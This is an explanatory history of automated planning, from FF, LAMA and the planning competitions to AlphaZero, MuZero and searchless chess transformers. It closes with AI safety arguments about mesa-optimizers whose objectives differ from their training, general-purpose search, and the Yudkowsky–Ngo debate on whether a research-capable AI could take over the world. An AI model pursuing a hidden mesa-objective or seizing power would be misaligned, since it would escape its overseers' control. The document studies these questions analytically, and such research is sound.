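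Even without delete lists, finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete, so most planners use a reasonably short one. Their estimate can then be higher or lower than the true distance. A planner that must guarantee a shortest plan needs an estimate that is never too high. It can use that estimate in A*, a search that always continues from the state with the lowest sum of actions already taken and estimated actions remaining. Katz and colleagues point out that most of the work in A* goes into proving that no better plan exists, which is unnecessary if any plan will do.

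### FF, LAMA and Fast Downward

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, short for Fast-Forward, made this estimate famous. From its current state, FF searches breadth-first until it reaches a state with a lower estimate, commits to the actions that lead there, and repeats the process from the new state. It first tries "helpful" actions, those that would achieve something its relaxed plan needs at the first step, which lets it ignore most of the actions in a large problem. If it gets stuck, it starts over with a slower, more thorough search.

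Applied on its own to the three blocks, this procedure first picks up B, because that lowers the estimate from five to four. No state within the next three actions has a lower estimate, so the search has to look four actions ahead, to putting B down again, lifting C off A, putting C down and picking up another block. The resulting plan works, but its first two actions are wasted.

LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal entered in a 2008 competition, adds a second source of guidance. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. A program can test for one by taking the easier problem without delete lists and removing every action that would produce the fact. If the goal is now out of reach, every real plan needs that fact. For the three blocks, the landmarks that are not yet true include:

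- the hand holds C
- A is clear
- the hand holds A
- the hand holds B
- B is on C
- A is on B

Lifting C achieves two of these landmarks and picking up B only one, so counting those that remain points to the right first action, whereas the other estimate pointed to the wrong one. Planners can also order landmarks sensibly, such as B on C before A on B, which helps them avoid STRIPS's mistake of achieving the wrong half of the goal first. LAMA uses both estimates, and after finding one plan it keeps looking for better ones until time runs out.

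LAMA is built on Fast Downward, a planner by Malte Helmert that won its part of the 2004 competition. A STRIPS description represents "C is on A", "C is on B" and "C is on the table" as unrelated propositions. C can be in only one place, so Fast Downward first replaces these propositions with a single variable for C's position. It can then examine which variables have to change before others can. Katz and colleagues call Fast Downward the most popular planning system. They also consider it uninformative to report that an experiment "used Fast Downward" without giving the settings, because researchers have added so many search methods and estimates. Researchers later used planners of this family as the baseline for measuring language models.

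### Why many problems turn out to be easy

These programs solved problems with far more states than any computer could visit, and the complexity results didn't explain why. In 2012 Nir Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed an explanation based on a measure they called width. Their simplest search runs breadth-first from the initial state but discards any state that doesn't contain a proposition new to the search. The next version keeps a state if it contains a new pair of propositions, the one after that requires a new triple, and so on. The width of a task is, roughly, the size of the smallest combination that the search has to track to be sure of reaching the goal by a shortest plan.

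Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, but only 121 propositions are needed to describe them. The simplest search therefore keeps at most 121 states, and the version that tracks pairs keeps at most 7,260. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that tracking pairs is enough to get one particular block onto another, however many blocks there are. They also split problems from earlier competitions into ones with a single goal fact each. Tracking single propositions solved about 37% of these, and tracking pairs solved about 88%.

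This search uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached. Its frequent success suggests that many benchmark domains are well connected, with few long detours between a starting state and any one fact. Goals that combine many facts are harder. A planner can achieve the facts one at a time, but this can bring back the detours of Sussman's anomaly. The findings on width don't contradict Bylander's result, since tasks that encode arbitrary programs can have a very large width.

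### Testing planners on domains their authors had not seen

To show that a planner is general, researchers have to test it on problems that nobody tuned it for. In 1998 McDermott and a committee organised the first International Planning Competition and agreed on a common language for tasks, PDDL. A PDDL task has one file for the actions and another for the objects, initial state and goal, so giving a planner a new goal means editing a few lines of the second file. Five planners competed in 1998 and 17 in 2000. The tenth competition took place in 2023.

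Katz and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers submit their programs and the organisers run them all on the same hardware, with the same time and memory limits, on domains prepared for that competition. Some domains target a known weakness. In Gripper, a robot carries balls from one room to another. The balls are interchangeable, so a search can waste most of its time on states that differ only in which ball is where. The tests grew large. García-Olaya, Jiménez and Linares López (2011), who organised that year's competition, reported 7,540 hours of computing and published the source code of every planner.

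The early competitions enforced the rule about new domains less strictly. In 2002 the organisers released the problems to the teams over two months, and the teams ran their own planners remotely on a shared machine. Long and Fox (2003) mention in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* that one team set some of its planner's parameters by hand. The organisers also reused a domain from the 2000 competition, based on the card game FreeCell. Still, the programs had to handle domains they had not been developed on, and the same program had to plan for satellites, delivery trucks and planetary rovers.

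Bacchus (2001) wrote in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* that the planners of 2000 were "orders of magnitude faster" than those of two years earlier. FF won the top award among planners given only the task description. It computed its own guidance from the actions instead of relying on a person for it, which makes it a general planner in a sense that GPS never quite was. The slogan that "uniform procedures will not work" proved too strong, at least for problems that someone can state in PDDL.

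### What hand-written knowledge added

The 2000 and 2002 competitions also tested the use of stored knowledge, with a separate category for planners whose teams could add their own knowledge about each domain.

TLPlan, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza began in 1994, searches forward from the initial state and uses advice written as rules about sequences of states. In Blocksworld, a rule might require that if a block and everything beneath it are where the goal requires, the next block placed on top must also belong there. The planner drops any sequence of actions that breaks the rule. The advice resembles Gupta and Nau's method, but it limits the search without dictating each move. *TALplanner* (Doherty and Kvarnström, 2000) describes a system that works in much the same way. TALplanner won the category in 2000, when Bacchus was running the competition and kept TLPlan out of it.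 *The Role of Logic in Planning* (Bacchus, 2000) credits TALplanner with a faster way of checking the rules, and Bacchus thought it would have beaten TLPlan on speed anyway.

SHOP2, from Dana Nau's group at the University of Maryland, uses hierarchical task networks. Its user writes methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones, and the planner keeps breaking tasks down until only basic actions remain. For example, a method for delivering a parcel to another city might be to take it to the local airport, fly it to the other city's airport, and deliver it from there. The planner uses a second method, for truck journeys within a city, at both ends. SHOP2 still searches, because it has to choose a truck and can try another method if one fails, but it only considers plans that its methods allow. If nobody wrote a method for driving a parcel to a neighbouring town, SHOP2 won't find that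 route, even if the actions permit it.

Knowledge added by people could make planners much faster. The WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*, a report from the winners' own university, gives figures for Blocksworld in 2000. TALplanner, which used such knowledge, consistently solved problems with 500 blocks in little more than a second. Among the automatic planners, only Fangzhen Lin's System R consistently solved relatively large problems, and it took 1,000 seconds for 50 blocks. System R also competed in the category that allowed added knowledge, where it solved the 500-block problems in a minute and a half. Comparing the two System R entries is more informative than comparing System R with TALplanner, because the two entries used the same system and differed mainly in the knowledge people had added.

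Knowledge was not the only reason for TALplanner's speed. SHOP (the predecessor of SHOP2) and System R also used hand-written knowledge, but on delivery problems with about 100 boxes they took at least 500 times as long as TALplanner. In FreeCell, all the knowledge-based entrants failed on some problems and produced very long plans for others, as did the automatic planners.

The 2002 results show how far the knowledge-based planners could go. The three in the first rows of this table had it.

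| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | yes | 894 | 894 |
| SHOP2 | yes | 904 | 899 |
| TALplanner | yes | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | no | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | no | 508 | 331 |
| FF | no | 284 | 237 |

The knowledge-based planners did better even though their totals include large problems that the organisers wrote specially for them. Long and Fox state that no automatic planner could solve these large problems. That seems too strong, because in their own results FF, an automatic planner, solved 70 of the 76 it tried.

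The advantage varied on the smaller problems. Where both planners found a plan for an ordinary STRIPS problem, TLPlan was on average about two and a half times as fast as FF. On problems where actions take time, it was about 19 times as fast as LPG, but that figure is inflated because Long and Fox took LPG's times from a version that kept searching for better plans. Both comparisons leave out every problem that only one of the two planners solved, so they are weak evidence about hard problems. Hand-written knowledge didn't lead to consistently better plans. TLPlan's and FF's plans were about equally good, and LPG's were better than TLPlan's in one of the two categories with timed actions.

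Long and Fox were also puzzled by part of the speed advantage, because in several domains the rules people usually wrote appeared to rule out no more states than an estimate like FF's already did. Possibly, checking a ready-made rule takes less computation than solving an easier problem at every state. Bacchus argued that much of TALplanner's knowledge follows logically from the actions, so a program could work it out before planning starts. If he was right, much of what people supplied was knowledge the planner could in principle have derived from the description it already had.

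Nobody knows how much human work the knowledge took. Long (2003) explains in *The Hand-coded Planners* that the organisers wanted to measure it but found no fair way, because teams differed in size and experience. A time limit would have rewarded large and practised teams. The schedule gives a rough idea of the work involved. Each team had two months to understand the new domains, think of rules, write them in the planner's language and test them. At least one competitor said that its results would have been significantly worse with less time. An automatic planner needed none of this for a new domain, so a fair comparison of speed would have to include the weeks of human thought that went into the hand-coded planners.

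The competitions support part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, since planners with domain knowledge could still solve much larger problems. But FF and its successors, which were given no domain expertise, kept raising the limit that the principle places on search alone.

### Someone still has to describe the world

An automatic planner depends on people to write its problem description, which must list every relevant fact and specify exactly what each action requires and changes. Katz and colleagues call writing an accurate and compact description a frequent bottleneck in using planners, and researchers have spent much of the past decade trying to get programs to learn such descriptions. Classical planning also assumes that the initial state is fully known and that every action has a predictable result. Other branches of the field relax these assumptions, though classical planners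 can sometimes cope with uncertainty too. Geffner notes that the best performer in the first competition with uncertain outcomes was a classical planner that ignored the uncertainty and made a new plan whenever something went wrong. This approach works much less well when mistakes can't be reversed.

The 2002 competition included a domain called Settlers, modelled on computer games in which players gather raw materials and build things. PDDL had no convenient way to refer to an object that doesn't exist until the plan creates it. The organisers supplied a stock of unused names instead, but most planners then had to list every role each name might play, and the number of possible actions grew enormously. Between them, the automatic planners solved only 6 of the 20 problems.

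The same competition included satellite problems whose stated goals were almost trivial, such as having each satellite point at a certain target at the end. The organisers judged plans by how much data the satellites collected, and the task files included this measure too. FF met the stated goals in as few actions as possible and collected no data. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected a lot, because the people who wrote their rules had understood what the satellites were for.

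Errors in the description cause similar problems. If someone describes a small table as having unlimited room, a planner will return a plan that is correct according to the description but fails when the real table fills up. More search can't reveal the mistake, because every state the planner examines comes from the same description.

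## 2016–2024: game-playing systems that combine search with learned judgement

The most successful planners in the competitions of 2000 and 2002 used advice that people had written for each domain to guide their search. Nobody managed to write good enough advice for the board game Go. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, so most positions allow far too many moves for a blind search, and experts struggle to write rules that explain why one position is better than another. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It searched ahead as earlier programs had, but it used neural networks, trained partly on games played by human experts, to choose which moves to examine and to estimate who was winning.

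Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what they built into it: the rules (including a way to score finished games), the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board or swapping the colours makes no real difference. It learned everything else by playing against itself.

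AlphaGo Zero consists of a search procedure, written in ordinary code, and one neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate between −1 and +1 of who will win. All the learned knowledge is in the network, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how well the system plays from stored knowledge alone, which they can't do with a human master.

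### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding about one position per round. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds for each move in about 0.4 seconds. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the search stores three numbers. *P(s, a)* is the probability the network assigned to the move, *N(s, a)* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q(s, a)* is the average of the estimates from those tries.

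Each round starts with selection. From the current position, the program takes the move with the highest value of *Q(s, a)* + *U(s, a)*, does the same in the position this leads to, and continues until it leaves the part of the tree it has explored. The PUCT formula defines the second term:

$$U(s,a) = c_{puct}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum over all moves *b* from the position is the number of tries made there so far. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the program explores. *Q* is higher for moves that have worked out well, and *U* is higher for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

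Suppose a position allows three moves, the search has made 100 tries there, and *c*<sub>puct</sub> is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, which gives these invented numbers.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.133 |

The program selects B, although A has the better average, because it has tried B much less often than A.

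The next step is expansion. When the program reaches an unexplored position, it adds that position's moves to the tree with their counts at zero. The network evaluates the position once, supplying the new moves' probabilities and an estimate *v* of the outcome. Earlier Go programs evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end, hence the name "Monte Carlo". AlphaGo Zero uses the network instead.

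Finally, the program backs the estimate up along the path it took, adding one to each move's count and including *v* in each move's average. If *v* is −0.55, which is bad for the player who chose B, B's average falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Its total is then about 0.16, so the next round selects A.

### How search results train the network

When the search stops, the program compares how often it tried each move. If it had stopped at the 100 tries in the table, it would recommend A, B and C with probabilities of 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02, where the network had given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search has looked at what happens after each move, so its recommendations are usually much better than the network's. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

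$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate of it. The search recommended move *a* with probability π<sub>a</sub>, and the network gave it probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. The last term, multiplied by a small constant *c*, penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers θ. In the example, the middle term of the loss is 0.68, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.58 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly.

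So the network learns to give immediately an answer that previously took 1,600 rounds of search. The next search uses this better network, finds even better moves, and provides new training targets. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so the search occasionally tries moves the network would have dismissed. In the first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself this way.

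Minton had found that saving too many search results could slow a planner down. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because its network stays the same size no matter how many searches it learns from.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go skills in a different order from people. Beginners learn early on to follow a ladder, a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training. This may be because a ladder is easy to follow one move at a time but hard to judge at a glance.

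### What the network can do alone

After a longer training run of 40 days, Silver and colleagues tested a player that chose the network's most probable move. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone reached 3,055, while AlphaGo Zero, searching for five seconds a move, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program, though nobody can check the formula for a gap that large.

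But 3,055 was already a high rating. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, and it used search and 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a network could nearly match it without looking ahead. That network had learned from search, though, so the result doesn't show that DeepMind could have trained it without search.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000, and judged them by features that people had designed. AlphaZero's better judgement made up for its smaller search.

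### MuZero and how much search matters

AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out where each move would lead. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), removed that requirement by learning the model it searches with. One learned function turns what MuZero has observed, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third gives move probabilities and an estimate of future reward for any hidden state. The tree search runs on these hidden states instead of real positions.

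MuZero's training requires a hidden state only to predict rewards, good moves and outcomes, not to describe the board. MuZero gets the legal moves for the current turn from the game itself, but deeper in the tree the search can try illegal moves and even continue past the end of a game. In practice the network quickly learns to give moves that never occur a very low probability. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set new records on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

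Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied how much MuZero searched. In Go, a network trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds, and it matched a program with a perfect model of the rules. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 rounds per move. MuZero played these games well even with a single round, which amounts to using the network's policy directly.

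They also varied the amount of search during training on the game Ms. Pacman. A network trained with six rounds of search per move, too few to try all eight possible actions, still learned to play well, but networks trained with more search did much better. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that learns the value of each action without planning, the final score was much lower. Search therefore mattered in Ms. Pacman largely because it produced knowledge, much of which the network could then apply without searching.

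*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) supports this over a wider range of tasks. It reports that search in MuZero helped most by providing better training targets and more informative experience, and that shallow search often did as well as deep search. When the tests differed from the training tasks, searching at test time helped only slightly, and only if the model was very accurate. Even with a perfect simulator, search in difficult environments failed without good learned guidance. This limits the advantage search had in the Blocksworld example, where an accurate description of the new rules was enough because the problem was tiny. In a large problem, the learned guidance also has to suit the new situation.

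### Chess without search

A network that can store the results of search might be able to store enough to make search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this idea by training a network to imitate Stockfish. They used 10 million games from the chess site Lichess, and these games contained about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This work produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

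The largest network has 270 million parameters and uses the transformer design that language models also use. It estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, using one forward pass per move, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It never generates the positions that might follow.

Ruoss and colleagues compared it with AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design) and Stockfish. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs. The puzzles are positions from Lichess in which a player has to find the whole winning sequence.

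| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, outcome estimates only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, outcome estimates only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| The 270-million network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

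The network solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, although its Elo rating is 171 points lower. Search adds between 440 and 693 points to the networks of AlphaZero and Leela, depending on which output the searchless player uses. These gaps are much smaller than the one in Go, but the searches were short, at 400 rounds per move, and Elo points from different games aren't directly comparable.

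The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs are better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The lower figure is probably the better measure of how the network compares with search, since the Stockfish settings that produced its training data scored 2713 against programs.

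A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network couldn't avoid this because its input doesn't include earlier positions. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or five, so the network could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. The researchers added a check for repeated positions. When the top five moves all looked almost certain to win, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The network therefore achieved its 2895 rating with some help from a search program in won positions.

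The network can't simply have memorised positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It must have learned something that carries over to new positions, but that could be very good pattern recognition or a compressed form of look-ahead. Among smaller versions of the network, all equal in size, those with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 solved around half, and 32 layers brought no further gain. The improvement would fit with layers carrying out successive steps of a calculation, but deeper networks are often better at tasks that involve no planning. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead in the internal calculations of a chess network.

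Leela's developers have taken searchless play further. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows their network finding the only move that draws, which sets up a fortress, a defence the opponent can't break down. Fortresses are hard for ordinary search, which can look many moves ahead and still rate the side with more pieces as winning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, using one forward pass per move, won all five games against a player rated above 2100, though five games are too few to show how strong the network is.

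### Unusual positions and altered rules

A searchless network might play well only in positions that resemble its training data.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this on their own network. They trained it only on Stockfish's preferred moves, which made it much weaker than the best network described above. They also removed about 2.5 million positions from the training data, including all those with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, and nearly always made legal moves.

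It did much worse on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights. It still made a legal move 90% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move in only 2% of positions. Its play may have been better than that 2% suggests, because White has so many winning moves on these boards that two good players could easily choose different ones.

In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns. But on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so the shuffled start handicaps them as well as the network, while Stockfish searches positions the same way in both games.

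They also tried a variant called Horde, which changes Black's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate. The network came last, behind even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine derived from Stockfish that supports chess variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 of 250 as Black, but their results table implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colours.

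The network's input has no place for a goal, so its wins as Black don't show that it pursued the new one. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and here it also happened to serve the new goal. Ordinary Stockfish couldn't take part because its search looks for a checkmate that can't occur. A search program handles a new goal only if someone has given it a way to represent that goal.

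### Why a new goal needs new training

AlphaZero's search gets its goal from the rules for scoring finished games. If someone changed those rules to match a chess variant in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins, the search would score finished games correctly. But most rounds of search stop long before the end of the game and use the network's estimate, which would still measure the chance of winning ordinary chess. The network's move probabilities would also keep directing the search towards moves that are good in ordinary chess. The planner FF doesn't have this problem because it computes a new estimate from whatever goal it receives.

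AlphaZero's training method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of the three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. MuZero would probably be even harder to redirect to a new goal, because its hidden states only have to contain what matters for its original rewards and may leave out facts that the new goal depends on.

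Later researchers have trained language models to carry out the search themselves. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned to write out a search tree as text. Its training examples covered trees one to three moves deep, with two to five options at each position. The model needs no separate search program, though some researchers had predicted that reasoning systems would need one. In one example, its direct ratings favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move by writing out a small tree. Search is therefore part of what the model has learned, but Stockfish's evaluations supplied the values in its chess trees, so the numbers it learned to write still measure the chance of winning ordinary chess.

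*Xiangqi-R1* (2025) also covers only one game, Chinese chess. It trains a language model on expert comments and program evaluations, then improves the model's moves and analysis with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Such models are hard to compare with people or with AlphaZero. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, finds that studies of people, chess programs and language models often use different concepts and standards of evidence. A direct test would be to explain a new way of winning to one of these models in words and see whether the values in its search tree changed to match.

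## 2019–2023: the argument that training will produce a general planner

AlphaZero searches because its developers wrote a search procedure for it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether training could also produce search inside a network that nobody had designed to search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

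By this definition a training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches for numbers that make a network perform well. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Developers choose what training rewards but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth extended this into a case for a general planner, which he called general-purpose search. Together, the two works make this argument:

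1. Training on varied tasks rewards methods that also work on new tasks.
2. Training favours compact solutions over long lists of special cases.
3. A search that can call itself on subproblems is compact, and it has to accept many different goals.
4. The heuristics that make such a search fast can come from a general method, or can serve many goals at once.
5. Therefore, training on sufficiently varied tasks will produce a general planner.

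This is an argument about what is likely, not a proof, and critics have challenged every step.

### Varied tasks

Training can find rules for choosing good actions, or the network can search for a good action when it meets a task. The rules have to work in every situation the network might face, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Hubinger and colleagues use a small formula to show why a wider variety of situations might favour search.

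They measure this work in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and there are *N* kinds of task that each need a completely different policy. It costs *f(x)* bits to build a network that can contribute *x* bits of its own search to any task. Training spreads the remaining bits over all *N* kinds, so each task receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

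In this model, training settles on the value of *x* that makes this total largest. In the following invented example, *P* is 10,000 and *f(x)* is *x*<sup>2</sup>, so powerful search is much harder to build than weak search.

| Kinds of task | Best amount of search | Stored knowledge per task | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
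| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of task, but with a thousand there is so little stored knowledge for each that training produces the best results by putting everything into search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important one is that each kind of task needs its own policy. In the formula, Blocksworld counts as only one kind of task, because the take-everything-apart rule works for every arrangement. Varied tasks favor search only if they don't share a shortcut like this, and counting the tasks doesn't show whether they do.

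"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) used chess as one example of a game where stored rules would not be enough. It argued that a network trained in a straightforward way to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Five years later, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without an explicit search algorithm. Their network is evidence against the argument if it relies on pattern recognition alone, but supports it if the network looks ahead internally.

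### Compact solutions

Suppose a network has to produce the path through one long maze. Storing every turn of a path with 10,000 junctions and two choices at each takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A program that solves any maze by searching can be shorter, at a few hundred bytes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a training procedure that strongly prefers short descriptions might produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it trained on only one.

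Wentworth explained why training might favor compact methods. If a method needs only some of a network's adjustable numbers, the others can take almost any value. Many more settings of the network will therefore carry out a compact method than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a compact one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a 2021 dialogue with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, he made the related point that an official who understands a goal can adapt to circumstances. A rulebook that led to equally good decisions without that understanding, he argued, would need a separate rule for every complication in the world, making it too long for anyone to write or use.

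But compactness favours the shortest method that works on the training tasks, which may not be a planner. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In Blocksworld, the rule of taking everything apart first can be described in one sentence, which is shorter than a description of even a plain search.

A short program can take a long time to run, but a forward pass allows only a fixed amount of computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect that pressure for speed would lead training to produce ready-made heuristics instead of search. Training also changes a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless. If so, no series of small improvements leads to a complete one.

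The limit on computation matters less for a system that can save its intermediate results, as reasoning models do by writing them out. So one of the better objections raised in 2019 to learned search is now much weaker.

Beren Millidge put more weight on how much computation each approach needs. His *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written while he worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways to find an answer. Direct optimization computes a solution for each new situation. Amortized optimization learns from many solved cases how to go straight from a situation to an answer, so the heavy computation happens once and each later use requires little.

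In a later essay, *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge considers a fully general system whose world model, planner and goal are separate parts that someone could swap freely. Such a system has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, in case another goal needs it. It also can't specialise in the tasks that come up most often. If developers only want a system for a few similar tasks, they can usually get a better one by giving up some of this flexibility. (The orthogonality thesis in the title, in its usual form, claims only that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. It doesn't claim that systems with interchangeable parts are cheap or likely.)

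This is a good reason not to expect a pure planner, but it doesn't rule out a planner that works alongside stored methods. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two, relying mostly on learned policies, though he is very uncertain. The balance should also depend on what developers want. A company that trains one model to answer any question has more use for general methods than a company that only needs a chess program.

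### Subgoals and shared heuristics

A system trained for a single goal might still need a planner that accepts many. In Wentworth's example, a route planner for a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can find a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento, then use the same procedure to get from Sacramento to Seattle. The General Problem Solver worked similarly when it turned an unmet precondition into a subgoal. A procedure that handles its own subgoals must accept goals other than the final one, so training could make it retargetable as a side effect.

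The range of those goals might still be narrow. A route planner's subgoals are all places, so calling itself on subproblems doesn't enable it to plan a dinner or moderate an online debate. Training can produce a planner for almost any goal this way only if the training tasks have very diverse subgoals.

Practical search also needs heuristics, and a heuristic that suits only one goal would make the planner less flexible. Wentworth suggested two solutions. A system could create new heuristics by problem relaxation, as FF does when it ignores the delete lists. Or it could learn heuristics that depend mainly on its environment. For example, a person with little free time can plan a meeting, a holiday or a shopping trip by first looking for a gap in the calendar. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, whatever the destination.

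AlphaZero's learned estimates, by contrast, suit only the goal it trained for. This is weak evidence against Wentworth, because AlphaZero never had any other goal, and a network trained on many goals might learn more widely useful estimates. But AlphaZero does show that combining search with training doesn't automatically produce such estimates.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that rewards in training strengthen whatever led to them. The result is a collection of "shards", tendencies that become active in situations like those where they formed. A network rewarded for reaching doors in a maze would develop a tendency to approach doors, and perhaps several competing tendencies, rather than calculate how to obtain the most reward. Millidge reads shard theory as a description of amortized systems. The theory also allows for planning, but it holds that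 many tendencies would influence the plans instead of one fixed objective.

### Red cars and blue cars

In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo suggested that AI systems might understand the world much better than people do while remaining much worse at pursuing goals in it. They could then help with research, including on AI safety, before any system was able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that research already involves planning. A scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will give different results depending on which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky argued that if a system learned to do this in a general way, it would have learned most of what it needs to pursue dangerous goals. He compared such a system to an AI that only drives red cars, which may never need to drive a blue one but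 could do so just as well.

The analogy explains the claim but doesn't support it, because we already know that a car's colour makes no difference to driving. Ngo asked whether the difference between doing science and seizing power matters as little. He pointed out that human evolution rewarded the pursuit of power, while training a network to answer questions would not. He imagined a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days that loses track of what it is doing after a week, because its training never required a longer memory.

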